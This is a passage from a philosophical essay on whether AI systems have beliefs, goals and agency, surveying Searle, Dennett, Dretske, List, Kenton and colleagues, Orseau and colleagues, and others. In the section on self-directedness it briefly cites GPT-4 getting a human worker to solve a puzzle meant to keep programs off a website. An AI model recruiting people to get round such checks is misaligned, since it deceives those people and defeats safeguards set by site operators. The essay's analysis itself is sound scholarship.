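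Searle could agree with all of this, since it is what he thinks about computers. Dennett goes further and says that people are in the same position. He imagines a man carried off in his sleep to a planet with "schmorses", animals that look exactly like horses. The first time the man sees one and thinks "horse", he is wrong. After many years among schmorses it is less clear that he is wrong, and nothing in his head determines when the meaning of his thought changed. Dennett argues that our inner states are about food or predators because natural selection favoured ancestors in whom such states did a certain job. He compares us to a robot built to keep its sleeping owner alive for centuries. If the robot's states have only second-hand meaning because it was designed, then so do ours, because natural selection designed us.

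Dennett passes rather quickly over a difference between the shopping list and us. The list borrows its meaning from a person whose thoughts already have meaning. Natural selection has no thoughts, so if our states owe their meaning to it, they have not borrowed that meaning from another mind. Dennett could answer that it is odd to be prouder of meaning that came from a mindless process than of meaning that came from an engineer. I think that answer is fair, and it shows that Searle needs to explain what gives human thoughts their meaning before he can say that machines lack it, though it doesn't show that a coin detector has beliefs. Searle's phrase "the causal powers of the brain" names what needs explaining but doesn't explain it.

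### What learning changes

Fred Dretske tried to explain it in a way that distinguishes the coin detector from the man. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and later work, he starts with the fact that some states carry information about others, as smoke does about fire. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature. It turns on the furnace because an engineer who knew it would indicate the temperature wired it that way. So the reason for the connection is in the engineer's mind.

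Learning can change what controls an animal's behaviour without an engineer. A bird that gets sick from eating a poisonous monarch butterfly afterwards avoids monarchs, and also viceroys, which are good to eat but look like monarchs. A state in the bird's brain that indicates monarch-like markings has come to control its behaviour because of what the state indicates. Dretske holds that the state thereby acquires a content of its own, which helps explain the behaviour. The bird is also wrong about the viceroy, regardless of what any observer says about it.

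A language model is more like the bird than the thermostat in that nobody wired particular internal states to particular outputs. Engineers wrote a training procedure that strengthened the connections that reduced the model's errors, and a state could gain influence because it carried useful information. If learning is what gives states content of their own, a trained network is a candidate for having such states. Their content would also stay the same if the network were put to a new use, as in the Panama example. Suppose a hospital sells a network trained to spot tumours to a bakery, which uses it to find burnt biscuits. The bakers can interpret its outputs as they like, but its training history still ties its states to tumours.

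The trainers chose what counted as an error, whereas nobody chose what made the bird sick. An objection based on this difference has more to do with where a system gets its goals than with where its states get their meaning. When a child learns to read, her understanding of the page is her own even though a teacher chose what to correct.

It is harder to say what a language model's states would be about. A model that learns by predicting text is corrected by text, so a state that tracks the word "Paris" might be about the city or only about where the word tends to appear. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found internal states in language models that reliably encoded where places are and when events happened, even when the prompts were reworded. We would expect roughly this if the model had learned something about the places, though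 a sceptic can say that it has learned where the places are relative to each other in the text. Training on tasks gives slightly better reason to think that a model's states are about the world, because whether the code it writes runs doesn't depend on what people have written about it.

So Dretske's theory removes the general reason for denying that trained systems have content of their own. It doesn't show that any such content belongs to a belief or a desire. A state that tracks latitude, for example, is not a desire.

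### Explaining a system by its goals

Dennett proposed a more direct test of whether a system has beliefs and desires, which is whether we can predict its behavior by supposing that it does. He distinguished three ways to make predictions. Suppose a coding agent has just run a test that failed. From the physical stance, we could in principle predict what it will do next by following the currents in the chips. From the design stance, we could read the surrounding program and learn that it will carry out whatever command comes next, but not what that command will be. From the intentional stance, we could suppose that the agent wants the test to pass and believes the fault is in a certain file, and predict that it will open that file. For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system, and there is no further fact about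 whether it really has beliefs.

Dennett denied that this makes beliefs a fiction. A Martian who could calculate the path of every particle would predict every movement of a crowd going to the opera. But unless he also saw that these people wanted to hear Handel, he would miss a real pattern, which is that they would still go to the opera if they took a different tram.

Many people find this test too easy to pass. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat "wants" the room at twenty degrees, though he noted that we gain little by saying so. In 1981, Ned Block described a more difficult case for this view, a machine that contains a vast table of every possible short conversation and looks up a sensible reply to whatever anyone types. We could predict it from the intentional stance as well as we predict a person, yet it doesn't work anything out. Wong concludes that if we looked inside a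 system and found nothing that could plausibly support agency, we would stop calling it an agent, however well it had behaved.

List keeps Dennett's test and changes its meaning. Having a driving licence is evidence that I can drive, but it isn't what my being able to drive consists in. In the same way, if we explain a system well by its beliefs and goals, that is evidence that it really has them, just as the success of explanations by gravity is evidence that there is gravity. This deals with Block's table, because evidence can mislead, and finding the table would outweigh the conversation. (List has applied the same approach to groups of people. His main subject here is free will, for which intentional agency is the first of three conditions.)

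List then answers the complaint that an AI system is "just" an algorithm. A person can also be described as just neurons, but nobody could explain from the neurons alone why she keeps her promises. To find out which level of description matters, List looks for what makes the difference to the behaviour. Suppose I raise my arm in a committee because I intend to vote yes. My arm would have stayed down without that intention, but it would still have gone up if I had formed the intention in slightly different circumstances, with my neurons in a slightly different state. So the intention controls the arm, rather than the exact state of the neurons. List thinks that if an AI system's behaviour varies with its representations and goals in this way, they are the causes of what it does.

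The Bun project, with its shared table of how long to keep each piece of data, illustrates what this would mean. If the table's entry for an item had been different, the code for that item would presumably have been different too. If a copy had found the same entry in another file, or worded differently, it would presumably have written equivalent code. If so, what the system registered about the item explains the code better than a list of the numbers in its processors would.

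Holtgrave suspects that we take the intentional stance only because we are ignorant, and a critic may say the same of such explanations. List replies that even someone who knew every number would want to know which changes would alter the outcome, and couldn't tell from the numbers alone. But this is also true of some explanations that don't mention goals. We explain a word processor's behaviour by its menus and files rather than its transistors, and we don't credit it with intentions. So List has to show that *intentional* explanations are indispensable, not just that high-level ones are, and whether they are will differ from system to system.

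He accepts that language models may give different answers to different users, or to the same question worded differently, which counts against their having stable beliefs. On this point he follows Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who reply that beliefs might be useful for predicting text, just as an accurate map is useful for getting from Prague to Toronto. Training for prediction could therefore produce beliefs without anyone intending it to. They say it is largely an empirical question whether it has.

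### Language agents and the "whole hog"

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini avoid part of this problem by considering the language model together with the program around it. Their "language agents" store observations, plans and goals as sentences in a memory, and the language model uses these sentences to decide what the agent does next. One of their examples is a 2023 experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in which twenty-five such agents lived in a simulated town. The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agents passed on invitations, asked one another to the party as dates and turned up at the right time.

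Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such systems have beliefs and desires on most of the leading theories of belief and desire. If a belief is a stored representation that guides reasoning and action, the sentence about the party qualifies. If a belief is a set of dispositions, the character has one, because it is disposed to mention the party, plan for it and go. If a creature has whatever beliefs best make sense of its behaviour, the character has a belief about the party, because that belief makes sense of what it does. Present-day coding agents with memory files also fit the description.

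One objection is that these sentences are in English, so their meaning is borrowed, like that of the shopping list. Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed a similar case in 1998, in which Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes the address of a museum in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. They argued that the entry is part of what Otto believes, because he uses it as other people use memory. If they are right, a written sentence can be part of a belief even though its meaning is borrowed. But Otto understands his notes. If the language model doesn't understand the sentence about the party, storing it in a memory file doesn't supply that understanding, and Searle's question applies to the model itself.

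Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), holding that systems like ChatGPT understand, know, believe, want and intend. They start from ordinary observations, such as that the system answers questions and makes suggestions, and think most philosophers start in the wrong place. They argue that answering a question normally requires knowledge, which requires belief, and that making a suggestion is an action, which requires an intention. They reject the objection that the system is "just" predicting words, because knowing how something works at a low level doesn't tell us what it does at a higher one. In their view, its mistakes and fabrications are no more evidence against agency than human ones are.

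This argument depends on the claim that the system answers questions in the sense that requires knowledge. We say that a cash machine asks whether we would like a receipt, without meaning that it is curious. The sceptic can accept every link between answering, knowing and intending, and conclude that because the system has no intentions, what it produces only looks like an answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that the ordinary description is the natural one and that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to call it loose talk. That seems more persuasive for a system that answers follow-up questions and corrects its mistakes than for a cash machine. Still, it gives little reassurance to a listener who was already unsure whether "Claude wrote the code" is literally true.

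### Role-play and make-believe

Sceptics can accept that talk of a model's beliefs is useful and still say that the beliefs belong to a character. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that a chatbot plays roles it has learned from text. They used the game of twenty questions to show how this differs from having a mind of one's own. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model outputs a statement that it has thought of one and answers the questions consistently, but if we regenerate its final answer several times, the object may differ each time while still fitting the earlier answers. The model seems to have had no object in mind and to have only been imitating a player.

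This is better evidence than the general point that models predict words, because a belief that should be there is missing. But it is evidence about a particular set-up, and a system that first wrote its object in a file would name the same object every time. A person playing twenty questions badly might also fail to choose an object and still have beliefs about other things.

In Fintan Mallory's fictionalism (2023), the users are pretending, rather than the machine. He suggests that when we talk with a chatbot, we are playing a game of make-believe in which it is a prop, as children treat a tree stump as a bear. Within the game, it is true that the chatbot thinks this or wants that. The game can be useful because the chatbot's behaviour makes some claims within it right and others wrong. On this view, we could use the intentional stance every day without believing that chatbots literally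 think or want anything.

Both proposals work better for conversation than for systems that change things. When an actor playing Macbeth stabs Duncan, nobody dies, and if the actor does injure his colleague, we explain it by what the actor was doing. But when a model playing a programmer deletes a file, the file is gone, and Shanahan and his colleagues don't believe there is an actor behind the role whose aims could explain the deletion. If they are right, the aims of the programmer being played explain it, and by List's test that makes those aims real rather than pretended. A fictionalist can reply that the model's training explains the deletion, just as the spring explains the clockwork spider's movements. The disagreement is then about whether training can also explain why the system deleted this file and kept the next one.

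### Whether acting requires consciousness

A sceptic may object that all of this leaves out consciousness, which people have when they act and programs lack. Searle developed this objection in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), arguing that a state is mental only if it is conscious or could in principle become so. On this view, a sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France, because she could bring the belief to mind. If Searle is right, a system that could never be conscious has no beliefs or intentions, so on the standard theory it never acts.

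Anscombe's question "Why?" suggests another route to the same conclusion. People who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing it, and it is natural to think of this knowledge as a kind of awareness. Zhang and Varshney's *Conceptualizing Agency* makes the point a social one. A man drawing a robot can tell a friend why he shaded the arm as he did, and the friend can question his reasons. If an AI tool did the shading, he may have to say that it just came out that way. Zhang and Varshney hold that the tool can't supply the missing reasons, because giving reasons takes place between conscious beings and the tool can only simulate it. But they mostly assert this connection with consciousness rather than argue for it. One could accept that giving reasons is social and still wonder why a system that explained its shading, took criticism and changed the drawing would not be taking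 part in it.

The usual argument against requiring consciousness for agency uses the zombie, an imaginary being that David Chalmers made famous. A zombie is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. A zombie who comes home after dark might flip the light switch and say that she is looking for her keys. If the bulb were dead, she would feel for the lamp instead. It seems wrong to say that her finger merely moved, as in a reflex. She seems to act without being conscious, which suggests that agency doesn't require consciousness.

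I doubt that this would persuade Searle. He could say that the zombie's finger moves the way a person's does when she acts, and that we are noticing only this resemblance. Pointing out that the zombie's knee could also jerk doesn't help, because we can find the same contrast in the clockwork spider. The zombie seems to be an agent because she has states that play all the roles beliefs and desires play in us. People who think those roles are enough will be convinced, but they already had no reason to require consciousness. We also can't learn anything from the case about an AI system whose states don't play some of those roles.

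In 1987 a Canadian, Kenneth Parks, drove some twenty kilometres to the home of his wife's parents and killed her mother, apparently while sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal on the ground that he had not acted voluntarily. The case seems to show that complicated, well-directed behaviour is not action if consciousness is missing, but the lack of consciousness may not be why we hesitate to call the killing something he did. Parks was on good terms with his wife's parents, and whatever guided him that night was also cut off from most of what he knew and cared about, which alone might explain our hesitation.

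A commuter may arrive home unable to remember making any of the turns, yet she made them in order to get home. For Searle, this is because she could have attended to the road at any moment, and for a functionalist, because the turns depended on where she wanted to go. Cappelen and Dever deliberately leave consciousness out of their case for AI agency, which they can do only if Searle's explanation is wrong.

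## Goal-directed behaviour as enough for agency

Cappelen and Dever don't require consciousness for agency, but they do require beliefs and intentions. Other writers drop those requirements too. They count something as an agent if it behaves in the right way towards its surroundings, usually by pursuing a goal and adjusting to circumstances, whether or not it has a mind. This makes what we have called minimal agency sufficient for agency. The view suits engineers, who can test behaviour more easily than they can settle what a belief is. But it is difficult to specify which behaviour qualifies without also counting a falling stone as an agent.

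### Levels of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders give three criteria for agency. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. It must be autonomous, meaning only that it can change its state without a stimulus, as a clock does. And it must be adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

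They add that these criteria apply only at a "level of abstraction", a choice of which features of a system to observe. For example, the owner of a spam filter sees it sort messages into her inbox or the junk folder. It responds when she moves a newsletter out of junk, re-sorts her old mail overnight without being asked, and over several months changes the rules it uses for newsletters. At her level of abstraction, the filter meets all three criteria. Its programmer sees a formula that takes in a message and a table of word counts and outputs a folder and an updated table. The table changes but the formula doesn't, so at his level the filter is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

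Neither of them is wrong about the filter. But we can also describe its owner as a collection of particles, and then the laws that govern her never change either, so she is not an agent at that level. Floridi and Sanders can accept this, because they hold that a thing is an agent only at some level of abstraction. They then need a reason to prefer the level at which she is an agent.

### Floridi on agency without intelligence

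In 2023 Floridi applied this way of thinking to language models, claiming that by building them we have "liberated agency from intelligence". A chatbot can write a good letter of complaint without understanding what a complaint is, so it acts successfully without any of the thinking a person would need to do the same.

Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, makes two objections. One is that the chatbot doesn't write the letter alone. Somebody who understands letters has to give it a suitable prompt, judge the result and correct it. Borrowing Nyholm's idea of collaborative agency, she concludes that the model and its user produced the letter together, and that this pair does not lack intelligence.

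This argument is less persuasive for systems that check their own work. Sumner understood the Bun project very well, but he could not have judged a million lines of code one by one, and the software corrected many of its errors by running tests. Floridi could still reply that a partner's intelligence doesn't make the chatbot intelligent, just as an interpreter's help doesn't mean that someone speaks Turkish.

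Van Lier also objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad to explain anything. Floridi and Sanders begin by describing an agent as a system that initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power on its environment, and they accept that at this level a man named Jan does not differ from an earthquake. Van Lier asks why we shouldn't just call both of them causes. The three criteria do exclude the earthquake, because it doesn't revise the rules that govern its behaviour. But they still count the spam filter as an agent, and someone who wanted to know whether Claude Code acts may feel that she has learned only that it changes with experience.

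Van Lier prefers to define an agent as something that things can be "up to". She applies this definition to the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system designs experiments and a robot carries them out, sometimes for weeks without human help. We could call the laboratory autonomous because it does work that only scientists used to do, or call it a higher level of automation because people fixed in advance how it forms hypotheses and which experiments its robot arm can perform. She leaves the choice open but thinks her definition at least raises the right question.

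Whether something is "up to" a system can be a strict or a loose test of agency, depending on what the phrase means. According to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), the philosopher Helen Steward holds that even the simplest animal agents could not exist in a fully determined world. If she is right, a program whose every step is determined by the one before is not an agent, however well it adapts. The paper itself takes a less demanding view, that a changing set of outside factors always limits what is up to an agent.

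In *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency* (2023), Van Lier argues that "agent" describes some research systems better than "instrument" does. For example, researchers are developing systems for quantum computers that detect an error and correct it during the experiment. These systems intervene as well as observe, whereas a microscope only helps a scientist observe. She allows that such a system can be active even if its overall role is instrumental, which fits what we found about the lookout and the guide dog.

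### Changing what an action leads to

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), mostly at DeepMind, proposed a stricter behavioural test in *Discovering Agents*. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, their rule for choosing what to do, if their actions affected the world differently. One of their examples is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent by this definition, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does qualify, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

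Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is in the left-hand square. The mouse can set off in either direction, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, it can get the cheese in two ways:

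- It arrives on the right and the cheese is there: 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.
- It slides to the left and the cheese is there: 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025.

Heading right therefore gives it a 70 per cent chance of cheese, and heading left gives it 30 per cent.

Now suppose we change the odds so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, and run enough trials for the mouse to find out. Going left now succeeds 70 per cent of the time and going right 30 per cent. A hungry mouse will start heading left and keep its 70 per cent success rate, while a clockwork mouse that always rolls right will drop to 30 per cent. The two mice behaved identically before the change, so watching them then would not have shown us which one was the agent.

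The same method can separate an end from a subgoal. Suppose cheese now arrives equally often wherever the mouse lands. If the mouse stops adjusting to the slipperiness of the ice, it was choosing where to land only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a full set of such experiments would identify the decisions and goals in a system. The proof assumes, among other things, that every agent responds optimally to every change, and real mice do not.

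It is less clear that the test avoids assuming that agents have minds. Kenton and colleagues write that an agent would act differently if it "knew" (their quotation marks) that the world worked differently. If the word has its ordinary meaning, the test already assumes that agents have beliefs. They also offer a more modest reading, in which a system becomes aware of a change by learning from repeated trials. This reading assumes nothing about minds, but it means they must count anything that learns this way as an agent, however simple it is.

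### Comparing two kinds of prediction

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer watches a system and tries to predict its behaviour using two families of models. A device model maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "if there is a wall in front, turn right". With an agent model, the observer assumes that the system has a goal and predicts that it will take the action that best serves that goal, apart from occasional mistakes.

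The observer begins by treating "agent" and "device" as equally likely. For each family she works out how probable it made the whole sequence of actions, averaging over the models in the family. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent models, and D is its probability under the device models.

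The evidence can mount quickly. Suppose a system takes ten steps, and the agent model gave each step a probability of 0.9 while the device model gave each 0.5. Then A is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35, and D is about 0.001. The odds in favour of an agent are about 357 to 1. But if someone then finds a device model that also gives each step 0.9, A equals D and the odds become even, although the system's behaviour has not changed.

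Simplicity matters as well as accuracy. In the most general version of the method, each extra bit in a model's description halves its starting weight, so a long list of special cases starts with much less weight than a short rule.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small simulated maze with a triangle and four coloured balloons. In the agent models, the goal was to reach one of the balloons. The device models based each move on the previous one and whatever lay directly ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. They also strongly favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because it was hard to get there at all by simple reactions. The method classified running in circles and following the walls as a device's behaviour.

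The result for the walls depends on which goals the observer allows. "Stay close to the walls" was not among the four goals, so the agent models could not use it. In another trial, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then changed course for another. Agent models did much better than the device models if they allowed for a change of goal, but worse if they didn't. The experiments were also very simple, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out before trying a related method in more complicated settings.

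Kenton and colleagues object that the method looks only at what a system actually does. It might therefore count their rock as an agent, since the rock does just what something that wanted to block the pipe would do. They also point out that the method is of little use when a system makes a single choice between two options, because the description of that behaviour is already about as short as it can be.

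### The thermostat, the chess engine and the black hole

A thermostat is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near twenty degrees" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. Kenton and colleagues exclude it because, if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. They do count the thermostat *together with* the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater.

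With a few lines of code, we could build a thermostat that passes the test without its designers' help. If it turned on the heater and the room got colder, it would reverse its rule. I doubt that this would change the mind of anyone who thought the old thermostat did not act. A defender of the test can say that the new thermostat is a very modest agent, with only one goal and one way of pursuing it. Critics may suspect that agency requires something else, perhaps that the room's temperature matters to the thermostat itself.

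The test also seems to exclude some animals. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually over the sea. If a brightly lit hotel stands behind the beach, many crawl inland and die. Crawling towards the light no longer takes them to the sea, but they don't adapt. By the reasoning about the thermostat, only the turtle together with the natural selection that produced it aims at the sea. Yet the hatchling seems to act when it crawls up the beach, at least as much as Frankfurt's spider does. Kenton and colleagues could reply that the hatchling may still pass the test for a nearer goal, such as reaching the light.

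The two tests give different results for chess engines. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes a move directly from the position, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short, which strongly favours treating it as an agent. Kenton and colleagues would probably disagree. They hold that the agent is the training process, and that a system whose training has finished is generally not an agent because it won't adapt if the effects of its actions change.

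Most chess engines also look ahead. They try out possible moves and replies on an internal board and choose the move that leads to the best positions. If we edited the engine's internal rules so that pawns could move backwards, it would immediately play differently, whereas a program that only reacted to positions would need retraining.

In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024), Patrick Butlin treats this difference as philosophically important. Reinforcement learning trains a system by making behaviour that brings reward more likely. Butlin argues that systems that learn in this way satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks that those that also use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. The engine moves its knight because its model represents the move as leading to a position it rates highly,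 which at least resembles Davidson's pairing of a belief with a desire. A sceptic who follows Searle will say that the engine's internal board is about chess only because we interpret it that way, but she can't deny that the engine makes the move partly because of its expected result.

Coding agents complicate the claim that a trained system no longer adapts. Suppose someone alters a command on Sumner's computer so that it deletes a file instead of copying it. A coding agent that finds the file missing will probably stop using the command, adapting through the text it receives while the numbers in its language model stay the same. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on Kenton's definition and call this "contextual" adaptation. They rank it below a robot gripper's ability to revise its own settings and a person's ability to rethink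 her whole strategy. They say such systems have "functional agency", and stress that this means autonomy in choosing the means to a given goal, not in choosing the goal.

A black hole looks like a more serious problem for the view that goal-directed behaviour is enough for agency. Whatever crosses its horizon ends up at the centre, whichever side it came from, and nothing can divert it. If a goal is an end state that a system reaches from many starting points despite interference, a black hole pursues its goal more reliably than any lion. It seems to fit Alex Flint's description of an "optimising system", which Kenton and colleagues quote. Flint requires only that a part of the universe move predictably towards a small set of configurations.

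The stricter accounts, however, do not count a black hole as an agent. It would pull in a passing star the same way even if swallowing stars destroyed black holes, so it fails Kenton's test as the rock does. For Orseau and colleagues, it resembles a falling stone. Saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the path without mentioning a want. Floridi and Sanders require an agent to change its own rules, which a black hole does not do. The black hole is therefore a counterexample only to the view that reliably reaching an end state is enough for agency.

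### Unity of purpose

Pursuing goals well at each moment may not be enough for agency if the goals conflict. Nicholas Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, uses the example of a guest at a buffet who wants food and also wants his friends' respect. He holds back because they will think less of him if he gorges himself, and this requires him to weigh the two goals in a fairly stable way. If he put food first at one moment and respect first at the next, he would keep undoing his own progress, even if he pursued each goal skilfully at the time.

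In an April 2026 summary of the argument, Shea explains why philosophers tend to overlook this requirement. Those who ascribe goals on the basis of behaviour already require coherence, because behaviour with no consistent pattern gives no grounds for ascribing any particular goal. But other philosophers think that goals are real states inside a system. Such states could exist without working together, so Shea thinks these philosophers must add coherence as a further condition. The need for coherence grows as a system becomes more capable, since a system with more goals and more ways of pursuing them can undermine itself in more ways. He concludes that engineers who want to make agents will have to design or train them for consistency.

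The copies of Claude that discarded one another's changes on the Bun project illustrate Shea's point, since each was making progress on its own piece of the translation. If Sumner had not stepped in, Shea would presumably say that the group of copies was not unified enough to be an agent, though each copy on its own might still have been.

Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, and he has to, because he accepts that people are often substantially incoherent. Coherence also can't be what distinguishes agents from thermostats, because a thermostat with a single goal never undermines itself.

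### Agency relative to a frame

By now the answers have begun to depend on choices that we make. Floridi and Sanders need a level of abstraction, Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables we put in the model, and Orseau's observer has to decide which goals to consider. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from four conditions that they take largely from Barandiaran and his colleagues, and argue that we can't apply any of them without first choosing what they call a reference frame:

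- An agent has a boundary. But when a person feels her way with a stick, we can draw the boundary around her alone or around her and the stick.
- An agent is the source of its actions. But whether a causal model contains such a source can depend on which variables we include.
- An agent has a goal. But we can say even of a broken thermostat stuck at twenty degrees that it has the goal of setting the temperature to twenty, and of a rock that it aims to convince everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle for dismissing such goals.
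- An agent adapts. But a fixed rule that turns different inputs into different outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule does.

Abel and colleagues conclude that the question of whether a system is an agent makes sense only relative to a frame, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

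Velocity suggests that this need not make agency unreal. A passenger asleep on an express train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Neither is her *real* speed, but the train's speed still matters to anything on the track. Once we say what we are measuring against, there is one correct answer. In the same way, the ordinary thermostat changes its output when the room cools, but doesn't change its rule when someone rewires the heater. People who disagree about whether it is "adaptive" can agree on both facts.

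The comparison with velocity is imperfect. If we know the passenger's speed relative to the train and the train's speed relative to the track, we can work out her speed relative to the track. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for converting between frames. In physics, all steadily moving frames are also equally good, whereas the frame in which the rock is trying to convince us of something is plainly a bad one. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might prefer frames that help us predict or explain. If so, "arbitrary" is too strong a word, and agency is less relative than velocity.

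Some of the relativity may also come from switching between systems. A thermostat and a thermostat together with its designers are different systems, so it is unsurprising if only one of them adapts. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection about boundaries and reply that the other three conditions also depend on a frame.

Searle would probably object that I raise my arm whether or not anyone has chosen a frame. But something can be relative without depending on an observer. The train moves at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track even if nobody ever thinks about tracks. Orseau's probability, however, depends on an observer, because it changes when she thinks of a better device model. It measures how much she gains by treating a system as an agent, and that gain may reflect only her ignorance, as Holtgrave suspected.

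## Whether goals given by others can be a system's own

Tests like Kenton's ask whether a system pursues a goal, not how it came to have that goal. Many people think that the second question is the one that disqualifies AI systems. Sumner's software moved Bun to Rust because Sumner wanted Bun in Rust, and a chess engine tries to win because its programmers wanted an engine that wins. On the goal-dependence test, a system whose ends all come from others is not an agent. The argument behind it runs:

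1. An agent has at least one end of its own.
2. An end that someone else gave to a system is not the system's own.
3. People gave AI systems all of their ends.
4. So AI systems are not agents.

The word "all" matters. The assistant who sends her boss's document is pursuing his goal, but she took the job for reasons of her own, such as paying the rent. Defenders of the test think AI systems have no such reasons.

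### Popa on whose goals they are

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), Elena Popa gives the example of a program that monitors its user's mental health. Without a complete list of warning signs, it learns to treat some of what the user types as a sign of danger, and then suggests a helpline. When the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm as a precaution. Popa counts the program as autonomous because it finds its own ways to pursue a goal as conditions change. But it is cautious because its designers wanted people to seek help, so we can't explain its caution by looking only at the software.

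Popa makes the same point about synthetic organisms that might one day reproduce. We can explain why rabbits reproduce without mentioning anyone's plans, but the synthetic organisms might reproduce because the researchers found this cheaper than making every generation from scratch. She concludes that although an AI system may behave as if it is following a goal, "the goal does not belong to the AI itself" but to the people who researched, designed and approved the system.

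Popa thinks that such behaviour may be enough for minimal agency, a notion she finds useful for distinguishing AI systems from hammers. But she denies that AI systems can be morally responsible, since only people set the goals. Suppose a robot toy learns to entertain a child by racing around the flat, and knocks him over. Popa would have us ask what the designers were trying to achieve and why they neglected safety.

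Popa's view would imply that AI systems are not agents only if every agent had a goal of its own, which she denies. She holds that only more advanced agents, such as adult humans, pursue their own goals.

Popa's conclusion about responsibility also needs more support than the fact that someone else set the goal. A hired killer is responsible for the murder even though his client chose the victim. Popa could reply that the killer adopted the client's goal to get money, which he wanted for himself. But that reply depends on what it means for a goal to "belong" to someone. It may be their idea, it may be for their benefit, or it may guide their behaviour. The murder was the client's idea and for the client's benefit, but the goal of killing the victim also guided the killer. Similarly, preventing self-harm was the designers' idea and is for the users' benefit, but it may still guide the program.

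A goal that guides a system differs from a purpose that people merely assign to it. If I decide to use my hammer as a paperweight, its purpose changes but the hammer stays the same. But if a company decided that its mental-health program should sell vitamins, the program would go on suggesting helplines until somebody altered it. So something in the program, and not just in its makers' plans, directs it towards helplines. This isn't enough for agency, since a washing machine will also finish its cycle after its owner has changed her mind. But it does show that a goal people give to a system can exist in the system and not only in their heads.

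### Being self-directed

Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill University, comes closer to the premise that Popa rejects. At the Montreal symposium he named interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness as three dimensions of agency. Floridi and Sanders also list the first two, but they ask only that a system can change its state without a stimulus, while he asks that it pursue its own ends. According to Facal, he thinks that AI agents are interactive and adaptive but that their goals are "externally assigned rather than self-generated". In one of his examples, GPT-4 was pursuing a goal set by its testers when it got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep programs off a website.

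Pursuing one's own ends is different from generating them. A thirsty deer looking for water did not choose to want water or come up with the goal itself. If being self-directed requires generating the ends one pursues, AI systems fail the condition, and so does the deer. If the ends only have to be one's own, the deer presumably meets the condition, but we still need to know what makes an end one's own.

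Van Lier's condition, that things must be "up to" an agent, avoids this problem. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, she and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil accept that every self-moving system starts with goals it didn't choose, supplied by a programmer or, metaphorically, by "mother nature". In their view, agents differ from other systems because they develop new goals while pursuing the old ones. A capuchin monkey learns from other monkeys to get food by cracking things open with a stone, and may then try to crack open every object it finds. On this account, a Mars rover isn't an agent because people decide both that it will explore and how.

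Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, though they thought one could argue that the characters in Park's simulated town were, at least within the simulation. It is unclear how much their condition requires. If the monkey cracks things open only to find food, its new goal is a subgoal, and coding agents form subgoals constantly. For example, an agent that can't find the cause of a bug may decide to write a small program to find it. But the monkey has a new end if it has come to enjoy cracking things open for its own sake, and it is much harder to say whether any AI system has acquired a new end.

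### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

An older form of the complaint is about originality. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. If the same is true of AI systems, their goals don't originate with them either.

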